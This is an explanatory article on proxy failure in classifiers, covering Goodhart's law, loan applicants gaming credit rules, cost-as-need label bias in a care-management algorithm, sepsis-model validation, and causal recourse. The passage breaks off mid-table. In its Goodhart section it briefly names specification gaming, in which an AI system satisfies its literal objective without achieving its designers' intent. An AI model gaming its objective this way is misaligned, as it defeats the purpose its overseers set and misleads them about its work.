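# When a classifier's predicted label stops tracking the real outcome: proxy failure in credit, hiring and medical triage

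## Predictions, recorded labels and outcomes

A classifier is a statistical model that sorts cases into categories, usually by giving each case a score. Banks use classifiers to choose among loan applicants, employers use them to screen job applicants, and hospitals use them to decide which patients to see first. Each uses the model's output as a stand-in for something nobody can observe at the time of the decision: whether the borrower will repay, whether the candidate will do good work, or how badly the patient needs care.

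Proxy failure occurs when a proxy diverges from the thing it stands for. John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024), in *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, proposed the term to cover a family of older ideas from economics, education and ecology. They modelled it on "market failure", and in both terms the failure can be partial, so a failed proxy may still hold a good deal of information, though less than its users suppose. For a classifier, the harmful form of proxy failure occurs when the prediction becomes favourable but the outcome doesn't change.

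### From the target outcome to the decision

The *target outcome*, written Y, is the real-world state that the classifier's owner wants to track, such as whether a borrower would repay. The *recorded label* is the measurable substitute for Y on which engineers train the model. The *prediction*, written Ŷ, is the model's output for one person, either a score or a yes or no. The *decision* is the action the owner then takes, such as making a loan, interviewing an applicant or admitting a patient. A *proxy* is any measurable quantity that someone uses in place of the target outcome. The recorded label and the prediction are both proxies, and either can be wrong while the other is right.

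A lender wants to predict whether an applicant would repay, but the label in its database is missed payments, over some period, among the customers it accepted. People tend to choose labels for convenience, and *Building less-flawed metrics* (2023) argues that what is easy to measure is rarely what matters most. One of its examples is nutrition research that relies on people's own reports of what they eat, which are cheap to collect but inaccurate and easy to falsify. Another is the h-index, a score for scientists that the physicist J. E. Hirsch based on citation counts, largely because a database already held them.

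Training then fits the model to the association between the inputs and the recorded label in past cases. The resulting score estimates the probability of the favourable label given those inputs. The estimate remains good as long as new cases resemble the old ones. New cases can start to differ for many reasons, one of which is that people learn which inputs the model uses.

The last step is the decision. The classifier's owner usually sets a threshold t and accepts everyone whose score reaches it. An accurate score can still lead to bad decisions if the owner sets t badly or uses the score for a purpose it does not fit. Decisions also limit which outcomes the owner can observe, because a lender that declines an applicant never learns whether that applicant would have repaid.

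### Acceptance, improvement and gaming

*Acceptance* means that the prediction changes to the favourable side, and *improvement* means that the target outcome itself does. The two look alike to the model's owner. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup, 2022) illustrates the difference with a hospital that screens visitors for Covid, using a model that predicts infection partly from symptoms. Taking cough drops may change the prediction for a visitor without changing whether the visitor is infected.

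*Gaming* is an action that brings acceptance without improvement. It need not involve cheating, since the visitor may simply have had a sore throat. John and colleagues put "gamed" in scare quotes for a similar reason, because people may only be responding sensibly to the incentives in front of them. König and colleagues allow that gaming may be justified where the predictor does something morally questionable, but they are much more critical of institutions that recommend it. They study *recourse*, which is advice to a rejected person on what to change to be accepted. An institution that guarantees acceptance in return for a change that improves nothing commits itself to misclassifying people. If it gives no guarantee, the person may spend money and effort on the change and then be assessed by an updated model that no longer counts it.

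In a hypothetical example, a lender has 1,000 applicants. Of the 500 with several accounts in good standing, 450 (90%) would repay a loan. Of the other 500, 300 (60%) would repay, making 750 in all. The lender accepts the first group and declines the second.

After the rule becomes known, 250 typical members of the second group open dummy accounts, which they keep in good standing but never use. The rule now accepts 750 people. Of the 250 newcomers, 150 (60%) would repay. The table compares this with a case in which the same 250 people instead improve their finances until they are as reliable as the first group, and their accounts reflect the improvement.

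| | Accepted | Accepted who would repay | Repayment rate among accepted | All applicants who would repay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 500 | 450 | 90% | 750 |
| 250 people open dummy accounts | 750 | 600 | 80% | 750 |
| 250 people become as reliable as the first group | 750 | 675 | 90% | 825 |

The last two rows have the same number of acceptances, so the lender can't use that number to tell gaming from improvement. It could use the total number of people who would repay, but it never sees that total because it has no repayment record for anyone it declines. It does see the repayment rate among accepted customers, but only after the loans have run for a while.

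If the lender earns $100 on each repaid loan and loses $400 on each default, the fall in the repayment rate from 90% to 80% eliminates its profit. At the start, it makes $45,000 on good loans and loses $20,000 on bad ones, a profit of $25,000. After the dummy accounts, it has 50% more customers, but it makes $60,000 on good loans and loses $60,000 on bad ones.

The result was less bleak for applicants, since the original rule turned away 300 people who would have repaid, and 150 of them got loans by opening dummy accounts. How much damage gaming does also depends on who does it. The 250 people who opened dummy accounts were typical of their group. If the more reliable members had opened the accounts instead, and 90% of the 250 would repay, the repayment rate among accepted customers would have stayed at 90%. Each of the 250 would still have been accepted without becoming more likely to repay,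 but the rule would have sorted applicants better than before.

### Calibration and discrimination

Owners of classifiers usually judge them by statistical measures, which detect different effects of proxy failure. One such measure is *calibration*, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Suppose the lender's model is perfectly calibrated at first, scoring applicants with several accounts at 90% and the rest at 60%. After applicants open dummy accounts, those scored at 60% still repay 60% of the time, but those scored at 90%, the group the lender accepts, repay only 80% of the time.

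In statistics, *discrimination* is the ability to rank people who will repay above people who will not, and is unrelated to unfair treatment. It is commonly measured by the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random positive case (here, a good borrower) scores higher than a random negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. At the start, 60% of the good borrowers have the high score and 80% of the bad ones have the low score. A good borrower outranks a bad one in 48% of random pairs and ties in 44%, so the AUROC is 0.70. After the dummy accounts, the same calculation gives 0.60.

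The lender can fix the calibration by relabelling the high score as 80%. The AUROC stays at 0.60 because the dummy accounts have put reliable and unreliable people under the same score, and relabelling cannot separate them.

Accuracy, the share of correct yes-or-no predictions, is a worse warning sign than either measure. If someone could check all 1,000 applicants, the rule would be right about roughly 650 of them at the start and 700 after the gaming. Accuracy rises because 60% of the newcomers would repay, so predicting that they will repay is right more often than predicting that they won't, and a $400 mistake counts the same as a $100 one.

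### Goodhart's law

The lender's experience has a precedent in monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply. Each chose a measure that had until then kept a stable relationship with national income, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account of the episode on a central-banking blog, grants that the oil shock and the inflation of 1973–74 would have caused some of this anyway. But the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures that central banks had chosen as targets.

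The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed at a conference in Sydney in July 1975 that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon ...". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference, traces the first reference to "Goodhart's Law" to his paper *Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience*, which it published in the conference volumes of 1976. Goodhart meant the remark as a joke with some observation behind it. He later told an interviewer, in Radix UK's *Big data*, that he is better known for this throwaway line than for perhaps hundreds of serious articles.

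Most people know Goodhart's law in the words of the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was writing about the auditing of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), and drew on a similar formula that Keith Hoskin had published a year earlier. Braganza (2022), in *Proxyeconomics, a theory and model of proxy-based competition and cultural evolution*, suspects that her phrase is the reason the law carries Goodhart's name.

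The 1975 wording fits classifiers more exactly because it concerns a relationship between two quantities. In the example, the relationship between holding several accounts and repaying weakens, although the accounts are still counted correctly. "Collapse" is too strong a word for the lender's case, since 80% of people with several accounts still repay, compared with 60% of people without them.

Goodhart may not have been the first to describe this problem. The American social scientist Donald Campbell held that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more it invites corruption and distorts the processes it is meant to monitor. Versions of this go back to 1969. In one of Campbell's examples, a school programme in Texarkana paid contractors according to their pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the answers to the test items. Manheim (2020), in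 *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, concludes that the two men noticed the problem independently and that Campbell did so first. Braganza goes back further, to the sociologist Robert Merton's 1936 essay on the unintended consequences of purposive action, and also lists Steven Kerr's paper on "rewarding A, while hoping for B". Merton's principle covers almost any plan that misfires, so Campbell has the better claim. Campbell's version is also richer because it includes damage to the underlying process as well as to the indicator.

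Later writers, including Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, split the law into formal variants. Others applied it to artificial intelligence, where specification gaming means that a system satisfies the literal objective its designers set without achieving what they intended. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) classes specification gaming as a manifestation of Goodhart's law.

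### Three routes to failure

A favourable prediction may not match the outcome because of a wrong label, changed inputs, or decisions that alter outcomes or data. Evidence that reveals one of these problems may not reveal another.

A recorded label can differ from the real outcome from the start, even if nobody changes their behaviour in response to the model. If a lender records "no missed payment in the first six months" as repayment, the model can favour people who default in the seventh. Analysts normally compute calibration and AUROC against the recorded label, so a model can score well on both and still fail to track whether people repay their loans.

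Even when the label is sound and the training data are honest, predictions can become inaccurate once applicants learn the rule and change their inputs. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) analyzes this problem for models that predict a continuous quantity. In its simplest version, an input has weight β in the published model, and inflating that input by an amount a costs the applicant ca²/2, where c sets how steeply the cost rises. The inflation raises the predicted outcome by βa, so the applicant's best choice is a = β/c. The prediction is then too high by β²/c, which means that doubling the weight on an input quadruples the error.

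In this version everyone inflates by the same amount, so the ranking stays the same and the statistician can correct the predictions by subtracting a constant. Applicants must still keep inflating, because anyone who stopped would rank lower. Hennessy and Goodhart describe an economy stuck with manipulation that costs money but deceives no one. The lender with the dummy accounts is worse off than their statistician, because only some applicants opened them. If the lender reduces the points it gives for having several accounts, it also lowers the scores of the 500 people whose accounts are genuine.

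**Decisions that change outcomes or data.** A lender that charges risky applicants a higher rate makes their loans harder to repay, and so causes some of the defaults that follow. John and colleagues recount a starker case from Hanoi in 1902, when the colonial government paid a bounty for rat tails and residents began to breed rats. When the programme ended, residents released the animals and the city had a surge of rats. *Performative prediction* is the technical name for prediction in which deploying a model changes the data it is later used on.

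Decisions can also change what is recorded without changing the outcomes. While the lender accepts only the first group, it collects no repayment data on the other 500 applicants, so it can't tell from its files that 300 of them would have been good customers.

One of these routes can lead to another. If the lender retrains its model after applicants open the dummy accounts, applicants with several accounts now get a score of 80%. The lender gains $100 on a loan that is repaid and loses $400 on one that isn't, so it breaks even at that score. A lender that requires an expected profit from each loan would then decline all 1,000 applicants, 750 of whom would repay.

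## Checking whether the recorded label measures the outcome

A poor label does damage before any applicant or patient reacts to the model, so it is the first thing to check. The check starts with naming the target outcome without looking at what the database holds. For a lender, the target outcome is repayment of the whole loan, not six months without a missed payment.

The next step is to trace who or what produces the label. Adebamowo, Adebamowo and colleagues (2026) write in *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* that labels are products of testing, coding, documentation and administrative rules, and "carry the imprint of those processes". If a patient's record shows no diabetes, the patient may not have it, or nobody may have tested for it. A performance rating depends on the supervisor as well as the employee's work.

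The builder needs an independent measure of the outcome, collected by a different process from the label, for at least a sample of people. The builder can then compare both the label and the independent measure across groups among people with the same score. If the groups have the same average label at each score but different outcomes, the problem is the label. If their labels differ too, the model has also made an ordinary prediction error, which better data or training might fix.

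### Medical cost as a label for medical need

Many American health systems run "high-risk care management" programmes, which give patients with complex needs extra attention from nurses and more primary care appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use commercial algorithms to help choose the patients. By industry estimates, these algorithms score about 200 million people in the United States each year. In 2019 Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined one of the most widely used.

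Outside researchers can rarely see how a commercial algorithm works, but this team had the inputs, scores, training objective and later outcomes for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital. The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, but not the patient's race, to predict their total medical spending the following year. The hospital used that prediction as a measure of need. It automatically identified patients above the 97th percentile for the programme and asked primary care doctors to consider those above the 55th.

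Obermeyer and colleagues counted active chronic conditions in the patients' health records as an independent measure. At the 97th percentile of the score, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results and vital signs also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function, anaemia and cholesterol. In earlier clinical research, differences this large in blood pressure and blood sugar were associated with differences in mortality of 7.6% and 30%, respectively.

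The count of conditions is itself a proxy, because a condition enters the record only after someone diagnoses it. If Black patients receive less care, their records probably miss more illness, and the true gap would be wider than the measured one.

The researchers then simulated the programme without the bias by replacing healthier White patients just above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The increase indicates how large the bias was, but no working model achieved it. The simulation used patients' actual illness counts, which a model would have to predict, and swapped patients in one direction only.

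Retraining had a smaller effect. The team trained three models on the same kind of data, each to predict a different label, and looked at the patients each model placed in the top 3%. Avoidable costs here are the costs of emergency visits and hospital stays.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black share of the top 3% |
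|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model does best on its own label, but none does very badly on the others. The Black share of the selected group varies far more, nearly doubling from the first row to the last.

The doctors who made the final decisions corrected little of this. Of the patients who entered the programme, 19.2% were Black. The share would have been 18.3% if the hospital had drawn patients at random from those with the same scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health within each score band.

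### Why accuracy on cost hid the fault

The algorithm predicted cost well, and about equally well for Black and White patients. At the median score, Black patients went on to have costs of $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Anyone who checked the model's calibration by race, using cost as the outcome, would have passed it.

The error came from using cost to measure need. Among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients. All the patients had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues suggest other causes, such as transport, the demands of work and childcare, distrust of the health system, and the way doctors treat Black patients. Predicting cost more accurately would have reproduced this gap more closely. The industry's standard comparison could not reveal the error,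 because the Society of Actuaries judged the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

Avoidable cost suits even a purely financial goal better than total cost, because the programmes save money mainly by preventing sudden deteriorations that put people in hospital, and they increase spending on primary care. Total cost was still a reasonable choice on its face, since sick people do cost more and the programmes exist partly to save money. A hospital that aims to improve health must also assume that the sickest patients gain most from extra help. Whether they do is also a question in setting priority for heart transplants.

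The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million of its own patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The company and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the rest of the model. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

A builder with several candidate labels can compare them on a small sample. In *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues (2025) call a fault that leaves accuracy equal across groups "performance-invariant bias". For each group, their method estimates how much data a model needs to learn the pattern of inputs among people who share a label. Very different estimates suggest that the label picks out different sorts of people in each group.

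A test of this method on the cost case used 1,024 patients, half of them Black and half White. Among high-risk patients selected by total cost, the amount of data needed differed between the groups by a factor of about 1.4 (0.47 on a base-2 logarithmic scale). Among those selected by chronic conditions, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. The method can flag a suspicious label with little effort, but it can't establish that a label is right, since two groups may look alike under a label that is wrong for both.

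### When extra inputs make predictions worse

Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) prove in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* that adding inputs can make a model worse when the label is biased. Engineers often include every input they have because they assume that useful ones help and useless ones do no harm.

Suppose that a model predicts a label L from inputs X, and an engineer adds another input, Z. Let d be the amount by which the addition changes a person's prediction. If each model gives the correct average label for the inputs it has, d averages zero among people with the same X. Rearranged slightly, the theorem gives the resulting change in mean squared error, measured against the target outcome Y:

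E[d²] − 2E[Cov(d, Y | X)]

The first term is the increase in error from moving predictions at all, and the second is the reduction from moving them in the right direction. If the label is the target outcome, the second term is exactly twice the first, so the error can't rise. The same is true if L differs from Y only by independent random noise. If the label is systematically wrong, the error can rise. If people whose predictions rise have outcomes no higher than those of other people with the same X, the new input makes the predictions worse.

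An input can make predictions worse even when it shifts them in the right direction. Suppose a hospital scores need from 0 to 100, and adding last year's spending raises half the predictions by 10 points and lowers the other half by 10. Suppose also that patients in the first half need 3 points more than others with the same diagnoses, and those in the second half need 3 points less. The mean squared error changes by the average squared shift, which is 100, minus twice the covariance between the shift and the true difference, which is 30, so it rises by 40. Adding spending would improve these predictions only if the true difference were more than 5 points, half the size of the shift.

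Zanger-Tishler and colleagues give a simpler rule for a single input that enters the prediction linearly. The engineer should leave the input out if, among people with the same X, it is related to the label and the outcome in opposite directions, or if it is unrelated to the outcome.

In an example from policing, living in a heavily policed neighbourhood affects the risks of arrest and offending in opposite directions when past arrests are held equal. Two people have the same number of past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed neighbourhood. Police there catch a larger share of offences, so that person has probably committed fewer. If neighbourhood has little effect on behaviour, that person is less likely than the other to offend again but more likely to be arrested again. A model that predicts arrests will therefore give the higher risk score to the person with the lower risk of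 offending.

To apply the rule, a builder has to know how the input relates to the true outcome, which usually nobody has measured. When Zanger-Tishler and colleagues studied 25,918 felony arrests in a large American county, they had real data on later arrests but had to simulate later offending. Leaving out the neighbourhood improved predictions if they assumed that people from heavily policed areas offended less than others of the same age and record. Including it helped if they assumed a strong enough relationship in the opposite direction. They suggest measuring the true outcome for a small subset of people where possible, and otherwise testing a range of plausible assumptions.

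The care-management case can be tested more directly because its public data, synthetic records that imitate the real ones, include both cost and illness. The researchers trained one model to predict cost from 150 inputs and another to predict it from only the 128 that described current health, without past spending or demographics. They counted how many patients selected by each model had at least three chronic diseases in the following year. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more of these patients, and it also selected more Black patients. Both models still used the wrong label, so a builder who can't replace a label may be able to limit the damage by removing inputs.

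Inputs with no plausible connection to the outcome are particularly suspect. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors. These aren't relevant to predicting strokes, but they are common in the records of people who use a lot of health care.

### Sepsis alerts and clinicians' suspicions

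Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals use models that warn staff about patients at risk. To train and test these models, researchers usually find past cases by applying rules to hospital records.

Under the Sepsis-3 definition, which is common in research, a patient has sepsis if organ function worsens by at least two points on a standard scale around the time of a suspected infection. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) counted an infection as suspected if clinicians ordered a culture of blood or another body fluid and gave at least two doses of antibiotics. The label therefore depends partly on what a clinician believed. The researchers acknowledge that a patient with sepsis whom nobody tested or treated counts as not having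 it.

A model can exploit such a label if its inputs also reflect the clinician's belief. Epic Systems, which makes electronic health records, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The inputs included antibiotics, so the score could rise because a doctor had already begun treatment.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) tested this by discarding the later predictions. The AUROC was 0.62 with data from before the patient met the sepsis criteria. Becker's Hospital Review reported a fall to 53% for predictions made before anyone ordered a blood culture. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reported an AUROC of 0.47 for predictions made before treatment began. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool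 for early sepsis detection* (2024) compared the model's accuracy at that stage to a coin toss.

In response, Epic told Becker's Hospital Review that other organisations, with different workflows, had published evidence of better patient outcomes. Dutta and colleagues cite one before-and-after study in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after an alert based on the model was introduced. But that study identified cases through billing codes. If staff had started looking harder for sepsis, they would have recorded more mild cases, and the death rate would have fallen even if the alert prevented no deaths.

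Data from 2023 on the same version showed little sign that it gave early warning. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, examined 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Houston. They report that the model's sensitivity, the share of sepsis cases it catches, was 14.7% within six hours of an alert. The median lead time was 0 minutes, and half of the alerts for patients with sepsis came after its onset.

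The sensitivity figure leaves out 1,703 patients with sepsis whose alerts came outside the six-hour window. Alerts within the window caught 10% of all 5,433 sepsis cases, and alerts at any time during the stay caught 41.5%. The alert was also live throughout the study, so it may have prompted some of the cultures and antibiotics that later counted as evidence of sepsis, and so helped produce the label it was meant to predict.

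### The second version of the Epic model

Epic released a new model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can train it on their own records. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 organisations still had the original.

Wong and colleagues compared the old and new versions of the model in 227,091 hospital encounters at four American health systems. The new model's AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and it was better on every measure at every site. When the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test (a blood test used when doctors suspect sepsis), the new model's AUROC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. When the model correctly flagged a patient, it was ahead of the clinicians by a median of 1.4 to 7.1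 hours, depending on the site.

This is strong evidence that the new model does more than copy orders already in the record, but it has two weaknesses. The analysis left out between 10% and 30% of the patients with sepsis at each site because they met the criteria within the first hour, before a blood count was available, when the model's scores are unreliable. The alerts were also live, so they could have increased the number of recorded cases, although sepsis rates stayed close to their historical levels, which suggests that the alerts did not add many.

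Dutta and colleagues avoided the second weakness by running the model without showing clinicians its scores. They trained it on records from the Mass General Brigham hospitals, using the Sepsis-3 definition, and then tested the same scores against three definitions of sepsis in 198,494 later encounters.

| Definition | Main use | What marks the onset | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
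| Sepsis-3 | Research and model development | A culture or antibiotics | 2.9% | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | Two or more signs of inflammation, with organ dysfunction | 1.2% | 0.94 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | A culture, antibiotics and organ dysfunction | 2.0% | 0.85 |

In the same patient records, more than twice as many patients meet the Sepsis-3 definition of sepsis as meet the SEP-1 definition. The model's AUROC is highest under SEP-1, but its alerts are most often right under Sepsis-3, partly because more patients meet that definition. A hospital that reports a single accuracy figure for the model should therefore say which definition it used.

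Limiting the test to predictions made before cultures and antibiotics did not change the AUROC under Sepsis-3 or the Adult Sepsis Event definition, and reduced it slightly under SEP-1. Predictions made before the first lactate order did worse, with an AUROC of 0.75 under Sepsis-3. Wong and colleagues found no such drop at their four sites, where the AUROC before a lactate order was between 0.81 and 0.90. The two studies may have kept different patients in the comparison. In the Mass General Brigham data, average precision rose from 0.24 to 0.38 under this restriction, which would make sense if the remaining patients had a higher rate of sepsis.

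Moving the cut-off earlier changes which predictions count, but not the label. Under Sepsis-3, a patient must still eventually receive a culture and antibiotics to count as a case. A model could do well on this test by predicting which patients doctors will suspect of having sepsis, and the test would still miss patients whom both the doctors and the model overlooked. Physicians' review of full patient records, which Wong and colleagues call the standard for judging such labels, would give a more independent measure. The review would have to include some patients who never had a culture, because the label cannot count them as cases even if they had sepsis.

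### One label per stay or one per prediction

A label also has a time window, and changing the window can alter a model's apparent quality as much as changing the definition. The Epic model gives each patient a new score every 15 minutes, so a tester has to decide whether to evaluate the model once per patient or once per prediction. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated version 2 both ways in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, using 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. The AUROC was 0.86 per patient and 0.62 per prediction.

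In the per-patient test, the researchers took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who developed it, and the highest score in the whole stay for everyone else. This makes the model look better than it is, for two reasons. It ignores false alarms that occurred more than eight hours before sepsis. Patients without sepsis also had less time to trigger a false alarm, because their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis. In the per-prediction test, the researchers went through each stay hour by hour, took the highest score from the previous two hours, and checked whether sepsis followed within the next eight.

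At the alert threshold that Epic recommended for initial evaluation, the researchers found 6 false alerts for every true one when they counted patients, and 24 when they counted predictions. The per-patient figure may suit a hospital that wants a list of patients to watch during their stay, but a nurse who has to respond to an alert immediately needs the per-prediction figure.

Other studies found a smaller drop. Wong and colleagues report a per-prediction AUROC of 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours, and Dutta and colleagues report 0.84 within eight. Both used versions that hospitals had adjusted to their own patients. Tuttle and colleagues tested the general version and calculated the AUROC separately for each hour of the stay before averaging, which kept the score from rising just because most sepsis occurs soon after arrival.

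Hospitals often deal with false alarms by muting the alert for a period after it goes off. Wong and colleagues recommend this because it greatly reduces the number of alerts, though they note that it doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the per-prediction AUROC fell to 0.53. Their explanation is that patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alarm early in their stay, which mutes the alert during the hours when it would have been right.

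## Sorting a model's inputs into causes and signs of the outcome

Once the label measures the right outcome, the builder can sort the model's inputs into *causes*, which affect that outcome, and *signs*, which are affected by it. In the hospital's infection screen, vaccination is a cause and symptoms are a sign. Both help the model predict who is infected, but changing the symptoms would change only the prediction, while vaccination also changes the risk of infection.

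### Causal graphs and interventions

A causal graph has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. In the infection screen, one arrow runs from vaccination to infection and another from infection to symptoms, but none runs from symptoms back to infection. The prediction is a separate node. Arrows run to it from vaccination and symptoms because the model uses both.

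An *intervention* sets a variable's value from outside, overriding its usual causes. On the graph, this deletes the arrows into that variable and leaves the others in place. Cough drops cut the arrow from infection to symptoms, so the symptoms go away but the infection stays. The arrow from symptoms to the prediction remains, so the prediction becomes favourable. Vaccination lowers the risk of infection, which in turn affects the symptoms and the prediction.

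Intervening on a symptom is therefore different from observing it. Visitors without symptoms are less likely to be infected, but suppressing a visitor's symptoms doesn't reduce the chance of infection. A model trained on past records learns how symptoms relate to infection, but not what happens when people suppress them.

To calculate the effect of an action, researchers give each variable in the graph an equation that calculates its value from the variables that affect it and a noise term, which stands for everything the graph leaves out. The graph and the equations together are called a *structural causal model*. To work out what an action would do for a particular person, an analyst infers the person's noise terms from their present data, changes the equation for the variable the person would act on, and recalculates the other variables with the same noise terms.

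König and colleagues wrote such a model for the infection screen, with deliberately simple numbers. Half of the visitors are vaccinated. Of these, 91% are free of Covid, compared with 9% of the unvaccinated, and symptoms match infection in 95% of cases. The classifier they trained on this data admitted everyone without symptoms, vaccinated or not. They assumed that suppressing symptoms took a fifth as much effort as vaccination, so it was the easiest way for a rejected visitor to get in. If every rejected visitor did it, the classifier's accuracy for this group would fall from about 95% to about 5%, because only the few people it had wrongly turned away before were free of Covid.

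The researchers then retrained the classifier on a mixture of records from before and after. The new version rejected all unvaccinated visitors, even those without symptoms. Cough drops now worked only for people who were already vaccinated, who make up about 13% of the rejected visitors under the example's equations. Retraining also hurt people who had done nothing, since about 65% of unvaccinated visitors without symptoms in the original population are free of Covid.

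### Three methods of recourse

A rejected loan applicant may want to know which factors led to the rejection, or what to do next. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) treats these as separate problems. An explanation of the rejection only has to describe the model, but advice has to be right about what will happen in the world when the applicant follows it. The main methods of generating this advice, known as recourse, differ in how much of the world they model.

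| Method | What it minimises | What must be true afterwards | What the analyst must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | Distance between the person's present inputs and the new ones | The model accepts the new inputs | The model |
| Causal recourse | Cost of the action | The model accepts the person, with at least a chosen probability | The model, and how the inputs affect one another |
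| Improvement-focused causal recourse | Cost of the action | The target outcome is favourable, with at least a chosen probability | How the inputs and the outcome affect one another |

A counterfactual explanation treats the inputs as if they could change independently. If a higher salary also leads to higher savings, the explanation counts two changes when the applicant has to make only one. Causal recourse corrects this, but it is still designed only to get the applicant accepted, so it may recommend an action that doesn't improve the outcome. Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues (2026) find this fault in most existing methods in *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse*.

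Security researchers study a very similar problem, in which someone alters an input slightly to make a classifier err. The altered input is called an *adversarial example*. *Towards Non-Adversarial Algorithmic Recourse* (Leemann, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2024) points out that methods for finding adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations solve the same mathematical problem, which is to find a point close to the original that gets a different prediction. Under the definition the paper adopts, the new point is adversarial if its true label doesn't match the new prediction. A bank that advises unreliable applicants to change only a sign is therefore giving them an adversarial example for its own model.

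Causal recourse and improvement-focused recourse each have an individualised and a group-based version. The individualised version needs the full structural causal model and uses everything known about the person. The group-based version needs only the causal graph, but it assumes that no hidden variable affects more than one variable in the graph. It averages over people who match the person on the inputs that the action can't affect. If the hospital recorded zip codes, for example, the group-based version would estimate the average effect of vaccination for people in the visitor's zip code, while the individualised version would also use the visitor's symptoms.

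### A worked example with one cause and one sign

Suppose an employer wants software engineers whose skill, Y, is at least zero on some scale. The employer sees each applicant's training, C, which is a cause of skill, and their public coding activity, S, which is a sign of it:

Y = C + U
S = Y + V

C, U and V are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1. These equations come from *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025), which applies them to psychiatric patients asking to spend a day outside.

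C and S each differ from Y by an independent error of the same size, so the best estimate of Y is halfway between them, (C + S)/2. The remaining uncertainty has a variance of ½. The probability that the applicant is skilled enough is therefore

P(Y ≥ 0 | C, S) = Φ((C + S)/√2)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The employer accepts anyone for whom this is at least 0.5, which means anyone whose C and S add up to zero or more.

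An applicant with C = −1 and S = 0 has a 0.24 probability of being skilled enough and is rejected. If the applicant uses a tool that generates coding activity and raises S to 1, the model's estimate rises to 0.50. The true probability is still 0.24, because the tool doesn't change Y. An employer who hires 100 such applicants would expect 50 to be skilled enough, but only 24 would be.

If the applicant instead raises C by 0.5 through training and the noise terms stay the same, Y rises by 0.5 and S rises by 0.5 with it. C and S now add up to zero, so the model's predicted probability is 0.50. The estimate of Y has moved from −0.5 to 0, so the true probability is also 0.50.

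A counterfactual explanation that changed only C would overstate the required increase in C as a full unit, twice what is necessary, because it would ignore the resulting rise in S. Causal recourse gets the increase right, but it would recommend generating activity whenever raising S by one unit takes less effort than raising C by half a unit. Improvement-focused recourse would never recommend that, since changing S alone can't raise the probability that the applicant is skilled.

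### How often advice leads to improvement

In 2022 König and colleagues compared the three methods on four simulated data sets, because nobody can observe what a person's outcome would have been under a different action. Two were abstract, with three inputs each. In one, all three were causes, and in the other, one was a sign. The third data set imitated a test of programmers' skill, with education and experience as causes and GitHub statistics as signs. The fourth was a more detailed Covid screen.

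The table shows the percentage of people who had a favourable outcome after following the advice, with the average cost in brackets. Both causal methods are the individualised versions, with a target probability of 95%.

| Data set | Counterfactual explanation | Causal recourse | Improvement-focused recourse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract, causes only | 41% (3.08) | 49% (2.44) | 95% (4.08) |
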